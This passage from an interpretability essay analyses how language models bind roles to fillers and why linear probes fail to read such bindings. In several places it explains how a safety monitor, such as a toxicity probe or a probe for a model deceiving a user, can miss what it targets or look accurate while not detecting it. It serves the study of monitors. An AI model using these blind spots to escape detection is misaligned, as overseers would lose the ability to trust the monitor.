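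A hand-made probe can get three of the four sentences right by counting cats and answering "same" only if there are two. A trained probe does worse if its training set contains all four sentences equally often. The average code is then the same for both answers, so logistic regression does best with all weights at zero, and the probe outputs 0.5 for every sentence.

A linear probe also fails when the role to read varies and is encoded in the activation. Suppose the activation contains a code for a sentence plus a vector for one of two questions, "who is chasing?" or "who is being chased?". The answer is "cat" for "cat chases dog" with the first question and for "dog chases cat" with the second, and "dog" for the other two combinations. Both answer groups contain each sentence once and each question once, so their activations have equal sums and no linear probe can separate them. Hiratani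 and Sompolinsky write unbinding as a sum of products between entries of the query and entries of the code. The query's entries act as constant weights when the query is fixed, but when it varies, the probe has to multiply entries of the activation, and the argument of Dawlah and colleagues is right in that case.

### New words

Suppose we train a probe to tell which of a doctor and a nurse is the agent, and then test it on a driver and a passenger. In a full tensor product, swapping the doctor and the nurse changes the code by

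$$(f_{doctor} - f_{nurse}) \otimes (r_{agent} - r_{patient})$$

A probe trained on the two word orders learns weights along this difference. When a driver and a passenger swap roles, its score changes in proportion to

$$(f_{doctor} - f_{nurse}) \cdot (f_{driver} - f_{passenger})\;\lVert r_{agent} - r_{patient} \rVert^2$$

If the four filler vectors are perpendicular, this is zero, so the probe gives both sentences the same score and its accuracy is at chance. Training set the per-pair scores for the doctor and the nurse but did not change those for the driver and the passenger.

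Real word vectors are not perpendicular, but that may not help the probe. Anything all four words share, such as referring to people, cancels in the subtractions. The result depends on whether the vector for "doctor" differs from the vector for "nurse" in the same way that the vector for "driver" differs from the vector for "passenger", and there is no grammatical reason to expect that. If the first product is negative, the probe does worse than chance.

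A probe at the word's own token should behave differently if the activation there contains only that word's pair. A probe trained on "doctor" as agent and as patient should then transfer to "driver" in proportion to $f_{doctor} \cdot f_{driver}$, so shared features now improve transfer. Dawlah and colleagues found transfer accuracy above chance at the word's own token and below chance at the end of the sentence, which fits this pattern, although they attribute the below-chance result to their probing set-up.

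Someone who knows the role vectors can avoid the problem by unbinding the agent role. This gives an estimate of the filler vector, which they can compare with the vectors for "driver" and "passenger" even if no labelled sentence contained those words.

### Familiar words in new roles

A probe can also miss a concept it was trained to detect. The vectors for "dog as subject" and "dog as object" are perpendicular whenever the subject and object role vectors are. If dogs were always subjects in the training set, the probe may put all its weight on "dog as subject". It would then output 0 for "cat chases dog", the same as for a sentence with no dog in it.

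Wattenberg and Viégas describe a hypothetical toxicity monitor that misses toxic tokens. Suppose a transformer layer adds information about the previous token to each token, so that the new vector is $t_i' = t_i + A\,t_{i-1}$, and let $v_{tox}$ be the direction for toxic content. Suppose also that researchers train a toxicity probe on the last token of each prompt, which is always a harmless function word. Toxic content can reach that token only through $A$, so the probe learns the direction $Av_{tox}$. The probe returns roughly zero on a token that is itself toxic, because $v_{tox}$ and $Av_{tox}$ are nearly perpendicular.

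Training on many tokens could instead give the direction $v_{tox} + Av_{tox}$, which detects toxicity in either place but doesn't distinguish between them. Similarly, a probe trained on "the model deceives the user" could miss the deception in "the engineer thinks the model deceives the user", where the whole clause is the object of "thinks". The training set therefore has to include the concept in every role where the probe should detect it.

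### Two clauses

With more than one clause, we can no longer use a linear probe to determine in general who is doing what. Suppose there are two people, A and C, and we want to know whether A deceives someone. The probe's output should not depend on the order of the clauses.

| Sentence | First clause | Second clause | Does A deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deceives, C helps | A as agent 1, deceives as verb 1 | C as agent 2, helps as verb 2 | Yes |
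| C helps, A deceives | C as agent 1, helps as verb 1 | A as agent 2, deceives as verb 2 | Yes |
| A helps, C deceives | A as agent 1, helps as verb 1 | C as agent 2, deceives as verb 2 | No |
| C deceives, A helps | C as agent 1, deceives as verb 1 | A as agent 2, helps as verb 2 | No |

Each of the eight different pairs in the table occurs in exactly one "yes" sentence and one "no" sentence. The two "yes" codes therefore have the same sum as the two "no" codes, so no linear probe can separate them.

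In the earlier example with John, Mary, Bill and Sally, two sentences had the same code. Here all four codes can be different, and the information is there. A linear probe can read each piece separately, such as the agent of the first clause or the verb of the second, but it can't combine them.

If A always comes first in the training and test sentences, a probe can score 100% just by detecting whether the first verb is "deceives". A researcher could easily overlook that the probe doesn't detect who is deceiving. With the clauses in the other order, the same probe gets every sentence wrong, labeling A as the deceiver only when C is.

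### Later layers can compute the combination

The strongest reply to these proofs is that a network has many layers, and a later layer can do the combining that the probe can't. Suppose a layer has two units with the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

$$n_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}([\text{A as agent 1}] + [\text{deceives as verb 1}] - 1)$$

$$n_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}([\text{A as agent 2}] + [\text{deceives as verb 2}] - 1)$$

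Each bracket is a linear readout that equals 1 if the sentence contains that pair and 0 otherwise. The sum $n_1 + n_2$ is 1 for both "yes" sentences and 0 for both "no" sentences. If the layer adds $(n_1 + n_2)\,v$ to the residual stream, a linear probe along $v$ separates the two groups perfectly from that layer onward. The proof no longer applies, because the activation now includes a vector for a combination of pairs. In effect, the network has created a more specific role, "agent of deceiving".

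Such directions can arise without training. Lippl and Stachenfeld analysed very wide networks with random weights whose input represented three components separately. A single nonlinear layer was enough to create some representation of the full three-way combination. Adding layers weakened the representation of single components and strengthened that of the full combination. In the limit of infinite depth, ReLU networks encode only the full combination. Wattenberg and Viégas also point to evidence that trained networks compute XORs of features.

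The proofs limit what a linear probe can read from a particular encoding at a particular layer. They don't show that a network fails to represent who deceives whom, or that no linear probe could find it at another layer. But someone building a monitor can't assume that the network has computed the combination of agent and verb they need. A thousand agents and a thousand verbs make a million combinations, and a network is unlikely to give each one its own clear direction. Even if a probe can read the combination at a later layer, the network may not use it, because random layers also produce combinations as a by-product.

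### Quadratic probes

Another option is to let the probe do the multiplying. A quadratic probe adds a weighted sum of products of entries:

$$c + w \cdot h + h^\top Q\,h = c + \sum_k w_k h_k + \sum_{k,l} Q_{kl}\,h_k h_l$$

If $h$ is a sum of bound pairs, and we leave out the constant $b$ for simplicity, the new term becomes $\sum_{i,j} B(f_i, r_i)^\top Q\,B(f_j, r_j)$. The probe can now score every two pairs that occur together, as well as each pair on its own.

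That is enough for both problems above. Multiplying the two columns of the toy matrix entry by entry and adding the results tests whether subject and object are the same. The sum is 1 for "cat chases cat" and "dog chases dog", and 0 for the other two sentences. For the two-clause problem, let $x$ be +1 if A is the agent of the first clause and −1 if C is. Let $y$ be +1 if the first verb is "deceives" and −1 if it is "helps". Both $x$ and $y$ are linear readouts, and $(x + y)^2$ is 4 for the "yes" sentences and 0 for the "no" sentences.

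Probes that use products of activation entries need far more weights than linear probes. Activations in Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models that Dawlah and colleagues tested, have 5,120 entries, so a linear probe needs 5,120 weights. A full quadratic probe needs about 13.1 million, one for each distinct product of two entries. Adding all products of three entries would take another 22 billion, nearly as many as the model itself has.

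There are cheaper versions. Dawlah and colleagues used 2,048 randomly chosen products, or about one in 6,400, which may leave out the ones that matter. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, instead restrict the weights to a low-rank form:

$$h^\top Q\,h = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_r\,(h \cdot u_r)^2$$

Each term projects the activation onto a learned direction $u_r$, squares the result and multiplies it by $\lambda_r$. With $R = 64$ terms and an activation of 5,120 entries, this takes about 330,000 weights. The two-clause problem needs only one term. Testing whether two roles have the same filler takes two terms per filler dimension in the general case, so 64 terms cover only 32 dimensions.

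The need for varied training data is harder to avoid. Lippl and Stachenfeld study kernel models, which score a new input by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs. A quadratic probe fitted by ridge regression is a kernel model. If the filler vectors are perpendicular and equally long, and the role vectors are too, the similarity of two sentences depends only on how many pairs they share. If the training set contains "wolf" in both roles but never "wolf chases wolf", that sentence shares at most one pair with any training sentence. Its score is therefore a constant plus one amount for "wolf as subject" and another for "wolf as object", as with a linear probe. Every training sentence containing "wolf" had the answer "different", so the probe will probably get "wolf chases wolf" wrong.

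The right weights can test whether the subject and object are the same word by multiplying their filler vectors, and this works even for words that never occurred in training. But ordinary fitting doesn't favor this general rule if a separate score for each combination fits the training data equally well.

Product terms can also do harm when a linear probe would have been enough. Lippl and Stachenfeld studied models that learn to add two numbers from examples in which at least one number is zero. If the code represents each number with 40% of its strength and their combination with the remaining 20%, their formula predicts that answers for new pairs shrink to two thirds of the correct value. This happens because the model assigns part of each training answer to the specific combination, and that part is missing when the combination is new.

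Oldfield and colleagues found small gains from low-rank quadratic probes over linear probes on a real monitoring task. The probes were trained to detect harmful prompts, using about 87,000 examples. The quadratic probes raised the test F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.4 to 1.5 points on three language models. They lowered it by 0.7 points on a fourth, despite doing better there on validation data. Oldfield and colleagues expect smaller datasets to require stronger measures against overfitting. Recognizing a harmful prompt may depend mostly on its topic, so these results are weak evidence of how much quadratic probes would help with bound content.

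To save computation, Oldfield and colleagues also tried running the linear part first and adding higher-order terms only when its output was uncertain. This would work for the two-clause problem if the training data were balanced, because the linear part would output 0.5 and the quadratic terms would then run. But if A had always come first in training, the linear part would be confidently wrong about the reverse order, so the quadratic terms would not run.

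## Do trained networks encode structure as role–filler products?

The limits on linear probes apply to activations that are sums of bound pairs. Language models aren't designed to produce such activations, so we need experiments to find out whether they do. A successful probe shows only that an activation contains particular information, and the rest of the activation could have any structure. A stricter test is to write a formula for the whole activation, replace the activation with the formula's output, and see whether the network still works.

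*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) introduced this test for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and summarize it in a single vector. In 2026, McCoy and colleagues extended the test to transformers, including large language models, under the name DISCOVER.

### Fitting a formula and swapping it in

Suppose a network reads a list of letters, such as Q M Z, and returns it in reverse order. Its encoder turns the list into a vector, and its decoder produces the output from that vector alone. After training the network, the researchers freeze it and approximate the encoder's vectors with a linearly transformed tensor product, $\hat h = W(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i) + b$. They fit the filler vectors $f_i$, the role vectors $r_i$, $W$ and $b$ by minimizing the squared difference between $\hat h$ and the encoder's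 vector. They then compute $\hat h$ for new lists and feed it to the decoder, with no further training. The approximation accuracy is the share of these lists for which the decoder produces the entire correct output.

A high score means that the formula preserves what the decoder relies on. It doesn't mean that the encoder multiplies fillers by roles, because the test covers only the finished vector, not how the network computes it.

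The fit can easily fail. If the roles are positions counted from the left, for instance, the vectors must satisfy

$$h(\text{QMZ}) - h(\text{QS}) + h(\text{VS}) = h(\text{VMZ})$$

because all the other pairs cancel. A network is free to violate this equation and countless others like it.

### Role schemes and the null hypothesis

Before fitting, researchers have to decide which role each letter has. The table shows five role schemes for the list N O T E.

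| Role scheme | N | O | T | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| Right-to-left | 4th from end | 3rd from end | 2nd from end | last |
| Bidirectional | 1st and 4th from end | 2nd and 3rd from end | 3rd and 2nd from end | 4th and last |
| Neighbours | between start and O | between N and T | between O and E | between T and end |
| Bag-of-words | present | present | present | present |

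The bag-of-words scheme gives every letter the same role, so the formula records which letters occur but not their order. This scheme is the null hypothesis that the network encodes no structure. If it fits as well as the other schemes, a good fit with positional roles is not evidence of binding.

In 2018, McCoy and colleagues applied the test to networks that read a string of digits and reproduced it. For a network that read from left to right, bidirectional roles gave an accuracy above 99%, left-to-right roles 87% and right-to-left roles 11%. For a network that combined the digits along the branches of a tree, only roles based on position in the tree worked. No scheme fitted a third network, which read in both directions, but that network reproduced only 83% of the strings correctly.

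The results for real sentences were much weaker. For the four sentence encoders of the time that the same study examined, the bag-of-words scheme did nearly as well as any other. Structured roles made a clear difference on only one of four follow-up tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another. For an encoder called SPINN, a classifier gave the same answer for the real and substituted vectors in 76% of cases with tree roles and 58% with bag-of-words roles. McCoy and colleagues suspected that these encoders stored the words plus incomplete information about structure.

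A possible reason is that the older sentence encoders were trained on tasks that required little information about order. Networks seem to encode order when their task requires it. In the 2026 experiments, McCoy and colleagues trained four types of small network, including two kinds of transformer, to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters. Bidirectional roles gave an average accuracy above 99% in eleven of the twelve conditions and 97.3% in the other, while bag-of-words roles did poorly in all twelve. But when the task was to sort the letters alphabetically, which doesn't depend on their original order, bag-of-words roles fitted reasonably well too.

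These comparisons also address the concern that a scheme does better only because it has more parameters. The bidirectional scheme did better than the neighbours scheme in all twelve conditions, even though it has 21 possible roles and the neighbours scheme has 729.

### Full stops in seven language models

McCoy and colleagues tested seven language models with between 1.5 and 27 billion parameters, using the activation at the full stop at each of five layers. Language models have no component that decodes this activation into the preceding text, so the researchers trained a separate small transformer to do it. A reconstruction counted only if every word was correct. The transformer recovered every simple subject-verb-object sentence, typically more than 85% of word lists, and typically more than half of a set of complex sentences.

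They then gave this small transformer the formula's output instead of the real activations. With the roles subject, verb and object, it again recovered every simple sentence. With bidirectional roles, it did about as well on lists as it had with the real activations, and often better on complex sentences. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, accuracy rose from 71% with the real activations to 96% with the formula.

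McCoy and colleagues conclude that the language model follows the role–filler structure imperfectly, while the formula does so exactly. This is plausible, but the formula also has an advantage because the researchers compute its output from the correct words in the correct positions, and a real activation may have lost some of that information. The high score shows that the small transformer relies on this structure, but not that the real activations are close to the formula's output.

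For complex sentences, the roles that fitted best were word positions. Roles based on grammar, such as "adjective of the subject", fitted clearly worse, even when McCoy and colleagues trained the small transformer to output a grammatical analysis instead of the sentence. The full stop seems to encode mainly the position of each word. A probe for the agent at this token may have no single "agent" role to read, and would then have to learn which positions agents occupy in each kind of sentence.

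### Replacing all the input activations in GPT-OSS

The full-stop experiments show what a specially trained network can read, but not what the language model itself uses. To test the latter, McCoy and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS-20b's activations with the formula's output at every layer, for every input token except the fixed text shared by all prompts. The model then had to answer using these replacements.

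The six tasks were solving arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 × 3, solving syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. GPT-OSS solved 76% of the syllogisms, 94% of the passives and over 96% of the problems in each of the other tasks.

In the best role scheme, each activation contains its own token and all earlier ones. The role of an earlier word depends both on its place in the sentence and on which token's activation contains it. In "The spy helped the poet", the activation at "helped" contains "spy" in the role "subject noun, as stored at the verb", and the activation at "poet" contains "spy" in a different role. With this scheme, GPT-OSS performed almost as well as with its own activations. The largest loss was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

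Schemes in which each activation contained only its own token did worse, so GPT-OSS appears to collect several bound pairs at one token. Roles based on word order did almost as well as grammatical roles on the three sentence tasks. But when McCoy and colleagues edited individual roles and fillers, the edits worked much better if they followed sentence structure.

This is stronger evidence than the full-stop results, because the language model's later computations had to use the substitute. But the roles came from a parser that the researchers wrote for each task. In the Python task, for example, the parser had already identified which letters belonged to the list `x`. The experiment is therefore evidence about the form in which GPT-OSS stores such facts, but not about how it works them out.

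### Analogies, probes and patches from one formula

Zhang and McCoy fitted the same kind of formula, which they call a tensor product encoder, to vectors for sentences such as "the carpenter will see the magician", using every combination of 77 occupations and five verbs. They measured the fit by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the vectors that the formula reproduces. $R^2$ was between 0.90 and 0.94 for three embedding models, but only 0.64 to 0.74 for the full stop's vector in three language models. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the formula fits language models less well because their training doesn't specifically make the full stop's vector represent the sentence.

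Unless the fitting went wrong, the missing 26 to 36% must come from combinations of words, which no sum over single pairs can reproduce. Only three words vary in these sentences, so all the variation in the activation comes from them, and the fitted formula had enough dimensions to give every bound pair its best-fitting vector. Zhang and McCoy used the last layer, which fits the earlier point that later layers can compute combinations.

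From the fitted formula, they derived several standard interpretability tools. One is the vector analogy. If we take "the doctor will see the patient", subtract "the doctor will help the student" and add "the lawyer will help the student", the result should be close to "the lawyer will see the patient". The formula predicts this, because all three steps together replace one bound pair:

$$h_{\text{lawyer}} - h_{\text{doctor}} = W\big((f_{\text{lawyer}} - f_{\text{doctor}}) \otimes r_{\text{subject}}\big)$$

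Zhang and McCoy computed the right-hand side directly and added it to the first sentence's vector. This matched or beat the usual method across about 44,000 analogies, even though it needs one real sentence vector instead of three.

The probes derived from the formula also did well on the language model Qwen3-8B, identifying the subject in 99.7% of sentences and the object in 98.3%. Ordinary trained probes identified each in 99.9%. In small recurrent networks, however, both kinds of probe sometimes failed. For one network trained to reverse sequences, they identified the first element in only 57 to 59% of cases. Yet when the formula replaced that network's encoder, the decoder got 99.96% of whole sequences right. Perhaps the first element's code is small compared with the part of the vector that the formula misses. That part would make a linear probe less accurate, but the nonlinear decoder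 could learn to compensate for it.

The third tool is activation patching, in which researchers copy an activation from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. One prompt begins "the linguist will see the student" and the other "the actor will see the student". Both end with "the student will be seen by the", which the model completes. Copying the right activation from the first run to the second changes the answer from "actor" to "linguist". Zhang and McCoy got almost the same effect by instead adding the difference the formula gives between the two subjects. The effects of the two methods correlated above 0.999 across layers and tokens in all three language models. Adding this difference leaves everything the formula misses unchanged, so those parts seem to matter little for this task.

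### Would a separate vector for every pair do as well?

None of these results shows that networks build bound pairs from fillers and roles. A network could instead have an unrelated vector for each pair, and its activations would still be sums of bound pairs.

A tensor product formula can copy such a network exactly if its filler and role vectors have enough dimensions. We can give each filler and each role its own entry, with a 1 there and 0 everywhere else. The product $f \otimes r$ then has a single 1, in a place reserved for that pair. The matching column of $W$ can be any vector, so the formula works as a lookup table with one column for each pair.

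The fitted models were large enough for this, because their filler vectors had more entries than there were words. In the experiment with simple sentences, McCoy and colleagues used vectors with 100 entries for 96 different words. Zhang and McCoy used at least 128 entries for 82 words. The number of separate pairs is also no reason to think a network couldn't learn them, since a template with 77 nouns and five verbs needs only 159 pair vectors.

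The derived tools don't show whether trained networks use role–filler products either. An analogy works if replacing "doctor" with "lawyer" as the subject always adds the same vector. A patch replaces one noun with another in the same role, and a probe only requires that different role–filler pairs have distinguishable vectors. None of these tools requires the vector for a word in one role to be related to the vector for the same word in another role.

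McCoy and colleagues acknowledge the problem and demonstrate it with two artificial networks. One encoder used tensor products of random filler and role vectors, and the other assigned an unrelated random vector to each filler–role pair. The researchers trained only the decoders, which learned to copy lists almost perfectly. DISCOVER fitted both networks well, even though only the first had any systematic binding.

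### Predicting pairs left out of the fit

To separate the two explanations, McCoy and colleagues left some filler–role pairs out of the data used to fit the formula. For example, the data might contain "scientist" as an object but never as a subject. If the network combines fillers and roles systematically, we can estimate the vector for "scientist" from sentences where it is the object, and the vector for the subject role from sentences with other nouns as subjects. The product of the two then predicts the vector for the missing pair. If each pair has an unrelated vector, we can't predict the missing one from the data.

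Some correct answers are possible without any such prediction. Suppose a list contains three withheld pairs. The formula can place all the familiar letters correctly, which leaves three letters for three empty positions. There are $3! = 6$ ways to arrange them, so guessing succeeds one time in six. With $n$ withheld pairs, the baseline is

$$\frac{1}{n!}$$

This is 100% for a single withheld pair, because only one letter and one position are left over, so the test is informative only with two or more withheld pairs.

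The test gave the expected result on the two artificial networks. The formula predicted the missing pairs for the tensor product encoder and failed completely for the other network.

Nearly all the trained networks scored well above the baseline. At the middle layer, all seven language models did so at the full stop, both for five-word lists and for two-clause sentences. At the first layer, some scored at or below the baseline. GPT-OSS passed on five of its six tasks.

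Most of these results depended on a penalty that discourages the formula from using more dimensions than it needs, which makes it harder for the formula to act as a lookup table. For activations at full stops in three language models, with five withheld pairs in each input, accuracy was 0% without the penalty and 86 to 90% with it. The penalty can't supply information that the activations lack. McCoy and colleagues chose its strength using one set of withheld pairs and then tested the formula on others.

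Arithmetic in GPT-OSS was an exception. In the trials used to set the penalty, accuracy with two withheld pairs was 43%, below the baseline of 50%. The test may explain this result more than GPT-OSS does. The researchers withheld three digits from each of the three number positions, so only 0, 7, 8 and 9 appeared in both the first and the second position. Four digits are very few for learning how the codes for two positions are related, whereas any two noun positions in the sentence experiments had 60 nouns in common.

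The other exception was a standard transformer trained to interleave letters. The same network had reached 100% in the trials used to set the penalty, which withheld different letters, so the failure may depend on which pairs are withheld.

Zhang and McCoy ran a smaller version of the test on embedding models. When they withheld seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects, the average $R^2$ fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 on sentences with withheld role–filler pairs. Most of these sentences contained one withheld pair and two familiar ones, which makes the test easier.

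The withheld-pair results are good evidence against a pure lookup table. But the small transformer only has to recognize the right word, so the systematic part of the code need only be large enough to identify it. McCoy and colleagues accept that networks may also store some pairs as separate units.

The researchers also withheld the pairs only from the formula, not from the language models, which had trained on ordinary text. So the test doesn't show that a model would correctly encode a word in a role it had never seen that word fill. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier networks that often made mistakes with "hedgehog" as an object after seeing it only as a subject. They suggest that training may make the codes for familiar combinations systematic without producing a rule that covers new ones.

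### What the fitted formulas leave open

In all these experiments, people chose the roles. That works for arithmetic and short template sentences, but nobody has a complete list of roles for ordinary conversation. McCoy and colleagues note that an earlier version of the method learned its own roles for a recurrent network, and they expect broader text to require a similar approach.

The best-fitting scheme may also contain more information than the network uses. Bidirectional roles reduce to left-to-right roles if the distance from the end is ignored, so they fit at least as well on any network that uses left-to-right roles. A good fit shows only that the scheme contains the information the network uses.

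The method also can't identify the type of binding, because the formula covers a family of schemes. The type doesn't affect the limits on linear probes, but it matters for writing a new pair into an activation or predicting how much the pairs will interfere with each other.

### The image model CLIP

CLIP, an older model that places images and captions in a shared vector space, shows that a network can learn to bind without learning a general rule. In *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2022), Lewis, Nayak and colleagues found that CLIP recognized single concepts such as "red" or "cube", but had trouble telling which colour belonged to which shape in scenes with several objects.

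*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) later located the failure in the comparison between images and text. A linear probe could recover which attribute belonged to which object from image embeddings alone or from text embeddings alone.

*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) explains how both findings can be true. Probes work because CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly the sum of one vector per object, with an $R^2$ of 0.92 for captions and 0.77 to 0.84 for three sets of computer-generated images. The vector for a red cube is also roughly "red" plus "cube", but this second sum loses the pairing, as with the red apple and the green pear. The pairing must be in what the second sum leaves out, and Uselis and colleagues found no simple rule for getting from concepts to object vectors. CLIP seems to have more or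 less memorized each combination, and its image and text encoders share no rule that would make their vectors match for new ones.

CLIP therefore comes close to having a separate vector for every pair, which the withheld-pair test largely rules out for language models. Compressing a scene into one vector need not produce separate pair vectors. When Uselis and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on artificial scenes with enough different combinations, the models also recognized objects they had never seen. The models that did so combined colour and shape by multiplication.

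## How do language models link entities to attributes across a text?

The formulas in the last section describe single vectors that collect several words, such as the vector at a full stop. But a transformer can also leave two words at separate tokens and link them with matching tags, as in the red apple and green pear example. When a text links a person to the country they live in, researchers call the person the entity and the country the attribute.

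### A link that no single vector contains

Suppose a network processes the text "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand," and adds a "first" tag to Alice and France and a "second" tag to Bob and Thailand. If the names are swapped, the vector at "France" stays the same, because it contains only France and the first tag. No probe on this vector, linear or nonlinear, can recover who lives in France. The vector at "Alice" changes because it now has the second tag, but it contains no country.

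To recover the link, we have to compare the tags at two tokens. Attention heads can do this. A head multiplies the vector $x$ of the current token by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and the vector $y$ of an earlier token by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. Apart from a constant factor, the attention score is their inner product:

$$(W_Q x)\cdot(W_K y) = x^\top M y, \qquad M = W_Q^\top W_K$$

This function is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each vector if we hold the other fixed. Let $x$ be a name $e$ plus the entity tag $b_E(k)$, and let $y$ be a country $a$ plus the attribute tag $b_A(j)$. The score then has four terms:

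$$x^\top M y = e^\top M a + e^\top M\, b_A(j) + b_E(k)^\top M a + b_E(k)^\top M\, b_A(j)$$

Only the last term compares the tags. If $M$ makes that term large when $j = k$ and keeps the other terms small, the head attends to the right country.

A linear probe can't detect whether a name's tag matches a country's, even when it is given both vectors, because its output, $w \cdot x + v \cdot y$, only adds a score for one tag to a score for the other. Testing for a match is the same XOR problem as testing whether subject and object are the same word. A probe that solves it needs the product $x^\top M y$. For activations with 5,120 entries, a full $M$ has about 26 million weights, but far fewer are enough if the tags occupy only a few dimensions.

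Transformers process text from left to right, so an attention head could instead copy "Alice" into the vector at "France". A probe there might then read the pairing directly. Experiments are needed to determine which method a model uses.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that language models use tags, which they named binding IDs. In their account, the activations for the $k$-th pair in a text are

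$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where $f_E(e)$ and $f_A(a)$ represent the words themselves. The two tags of a pair can be different vectors, as long as the model can recognize that they belong together.

Most of the experiments used LLaMA-30B and short texts in which two people live in the capitals of two countries, for example Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The model then had to name the city where one of them lives.

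The first test was for factorizability, meaning that we can exchange one word's activations without disturbing the links. Suppose a second text begins with Carol, who lives in the capital city of Italy. Feng and Steinhardt copied the activations at the first country in such a text into the original text at all layers, and held the activations at the other words fixed. For questions about Alice, the model then gave the capital of the new country. When they replaced both the name and the country, the model answered correctly for the new name and spread its probability about evenly for the old one.

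The second test was for position independence. LLaMA applies position information inside each attention step, so researchers can change a token's apparent position without changing its content. Swapping the positions of the two names made almost no difference. Swapping the positions of the countries had a small effect, which Feng and Steinhardt attribute to a bias toward later countries, whichever person the question was about.

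They then edited the tags directly. They estimated the difference between the second and first attribute tags by averaging activations over 500 samples and subtracting. Adding this difference to the first country's activations and subtracting it from the second's should exchange the tags. Accuracy on the original pairing fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Exchanging the tags on the names had the same effect. Exchanging the tags on both the names and the countries restored accuracy to at least 97%, as expected if only the match between tags matters. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

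The tags also seem to form a continuous space. In LLaMA-13B, Feng and Steinhardt removed the difference between the two tags, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then added various weighted sums of the tag differences they had measured. Accuracy stayed near 50% when the two new tags were close together and was high when they were far apart, even for sums with negative weights. They speculate that attention heads compare the tags, since the attention score could measure the distance between them.

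Tags measured on one task partly worked on another. With three pairs, where chance was 33%, accuracy on the capitals task was 88% with its own tags, 80% with tags from a task about food, and 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes.

Multiple-choice questions were an exception. Feng and Steinhardt gave Tulu-13B, a fine-tuned model, the options "C: Negative" and "A: Positive". They then took the activations of two tokens, the ending "ative" and the white space after it, from a text with the labels swapped. Copying these activations into the model's run on the original text was almost enough to reverse its choice of label. The two tokens are the same in both texts, so the model had stored the label together with the option, and a probe on the right token could find the complete pair.

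### Tags that follow the order of mention

The binding ID experiments show that tags exist, but not what they represent. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the tags mostly follow the order in which a text introduces things. Their texts listed seven boxes and their contents, for example coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They collected activations for the box named in the question and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which vectors vary most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the activations lined up along one direction in the order the text introduced the boxes.

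Moving the first box's activation along this direction changed which object the model named as its contents. In one example, six steps of increasing size gave "stone", "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat". These matched the contents of the next six boxes, except that the third box held a coat, not a map. Averaged over many texts, each object's score peaked at roughly the step that matched its place in the list. Dai and colleagues found similar directions in Llama3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia.

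Order is easy to confuse with position in the text, because the third box also appears later than the second. A preprint of the same study, *Representational Analysis of Binding in Large Language Models* (2024), describes several ways to separate the two. Inserting a long run of interjections such as "ah" after the first pair moved all later boxes without changing their order, and the same steps still selected the same objects. When texts began with filler phrases of different lengths, the direction had almost no correlation with token position.

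In another test in the preprint, the researchers scattered the same objects and boxes through text that didn't say what was in which box. The order values of objects and boxes still correlated strongly, though less than before. A matching index therefore doesn't prove that a text links two things, because they may only have appeared in the same order.

### A grid of entities and relations

A single index is not enough when a text gives several facts about each entity. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studied short stories about three entities with four relations each. In one story, a boot was manufactured in Mexico, designed in Jordan, exported to Turkey and banned in India, and a radio and a chair each had four countries of their own.

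In one experiment, researchers gave every attribute two numbers, an entity index and a relation index. Jordan, for example, is (1, 2) because it belongs to the first entity and the second relation. They then predicted both numbers with a linear regression that first reduces the activation to a few dimensions. At layer 15 of Llama3-8B-Instruct, between two and five dimensions were enough for nearly perfect predictions, while regressions on random labels failed. When they plotted the best two dimensions, the attributes formed a rough grid, with entities along one axis and relations along the other. Qwen3-8B gave similar results.

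To test whether the model uses the grid, Dai and colleagues asked it questions that gave the relation only by example, such as "If Sean goes with Perm, what goes with Jose?" Since Sean lives in Perm, the model had to infer that the question was about where Jose lives. They moved the activation of the correct answer, Berlin, to 10,000 points across the grid. Berlin's score was highest in its own cell and fell smoothly with distance. In a second experiment, shifting the example's relation index by one lowered the score of the original answer and raised that of the attribute in the neighbouring cell.

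A control experiment compared pushing attribute activations along the grid's directions with pushing them along random ones. Accuracy fell sharply in the first case and little or not at all in the second. The index shifts are more convincing than this control, because most random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions probably have little to do with the task, and an arbitrary disturbance wouldn't be expected to favour one particular wrong answer.

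A grid learned on one kind of story often predicted poorly on another, for example from cities to jobs. Dai and colleagues improved the fit by adding the average difference between the two kinds of story, computed separately for each cell. This moves each cell's average exactly onto its counterpart, so some improvement was guaranteed. Using a single shift for all cells would test more strictly whether the two kinds of story share a grid.

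The relation axis also partly reflects meaning. In stories about jobs, attributes with similar relations, such as "works as" and "serves as", had similar codes, while attributes with "hates being" had more distant ones.

What a probe can read from such an index depends on the type of probe. Suppose the indices 1, 2 and 3 lie in order on a straight line. A yes-or-no linear probe for "second entity" must fail, because its score either rises or falls along the whole line and so can't be highest in the middle. A probe with one score per index can succeed. If $z$ is the position on the line, the scores

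$$s_k = kz - \frac{k^2}{2}$$

are all linear in $z$, and the largest belongs to the index closest to $z$. A negative result from a yes-or-no probe could therefore mean only that the researcher trained the wrong kind of linear probe. Even a successful one only tells us that Berlin belongs to the second person. To find out that this person is Jose, we need the index at another token.

### Position, names and pointers

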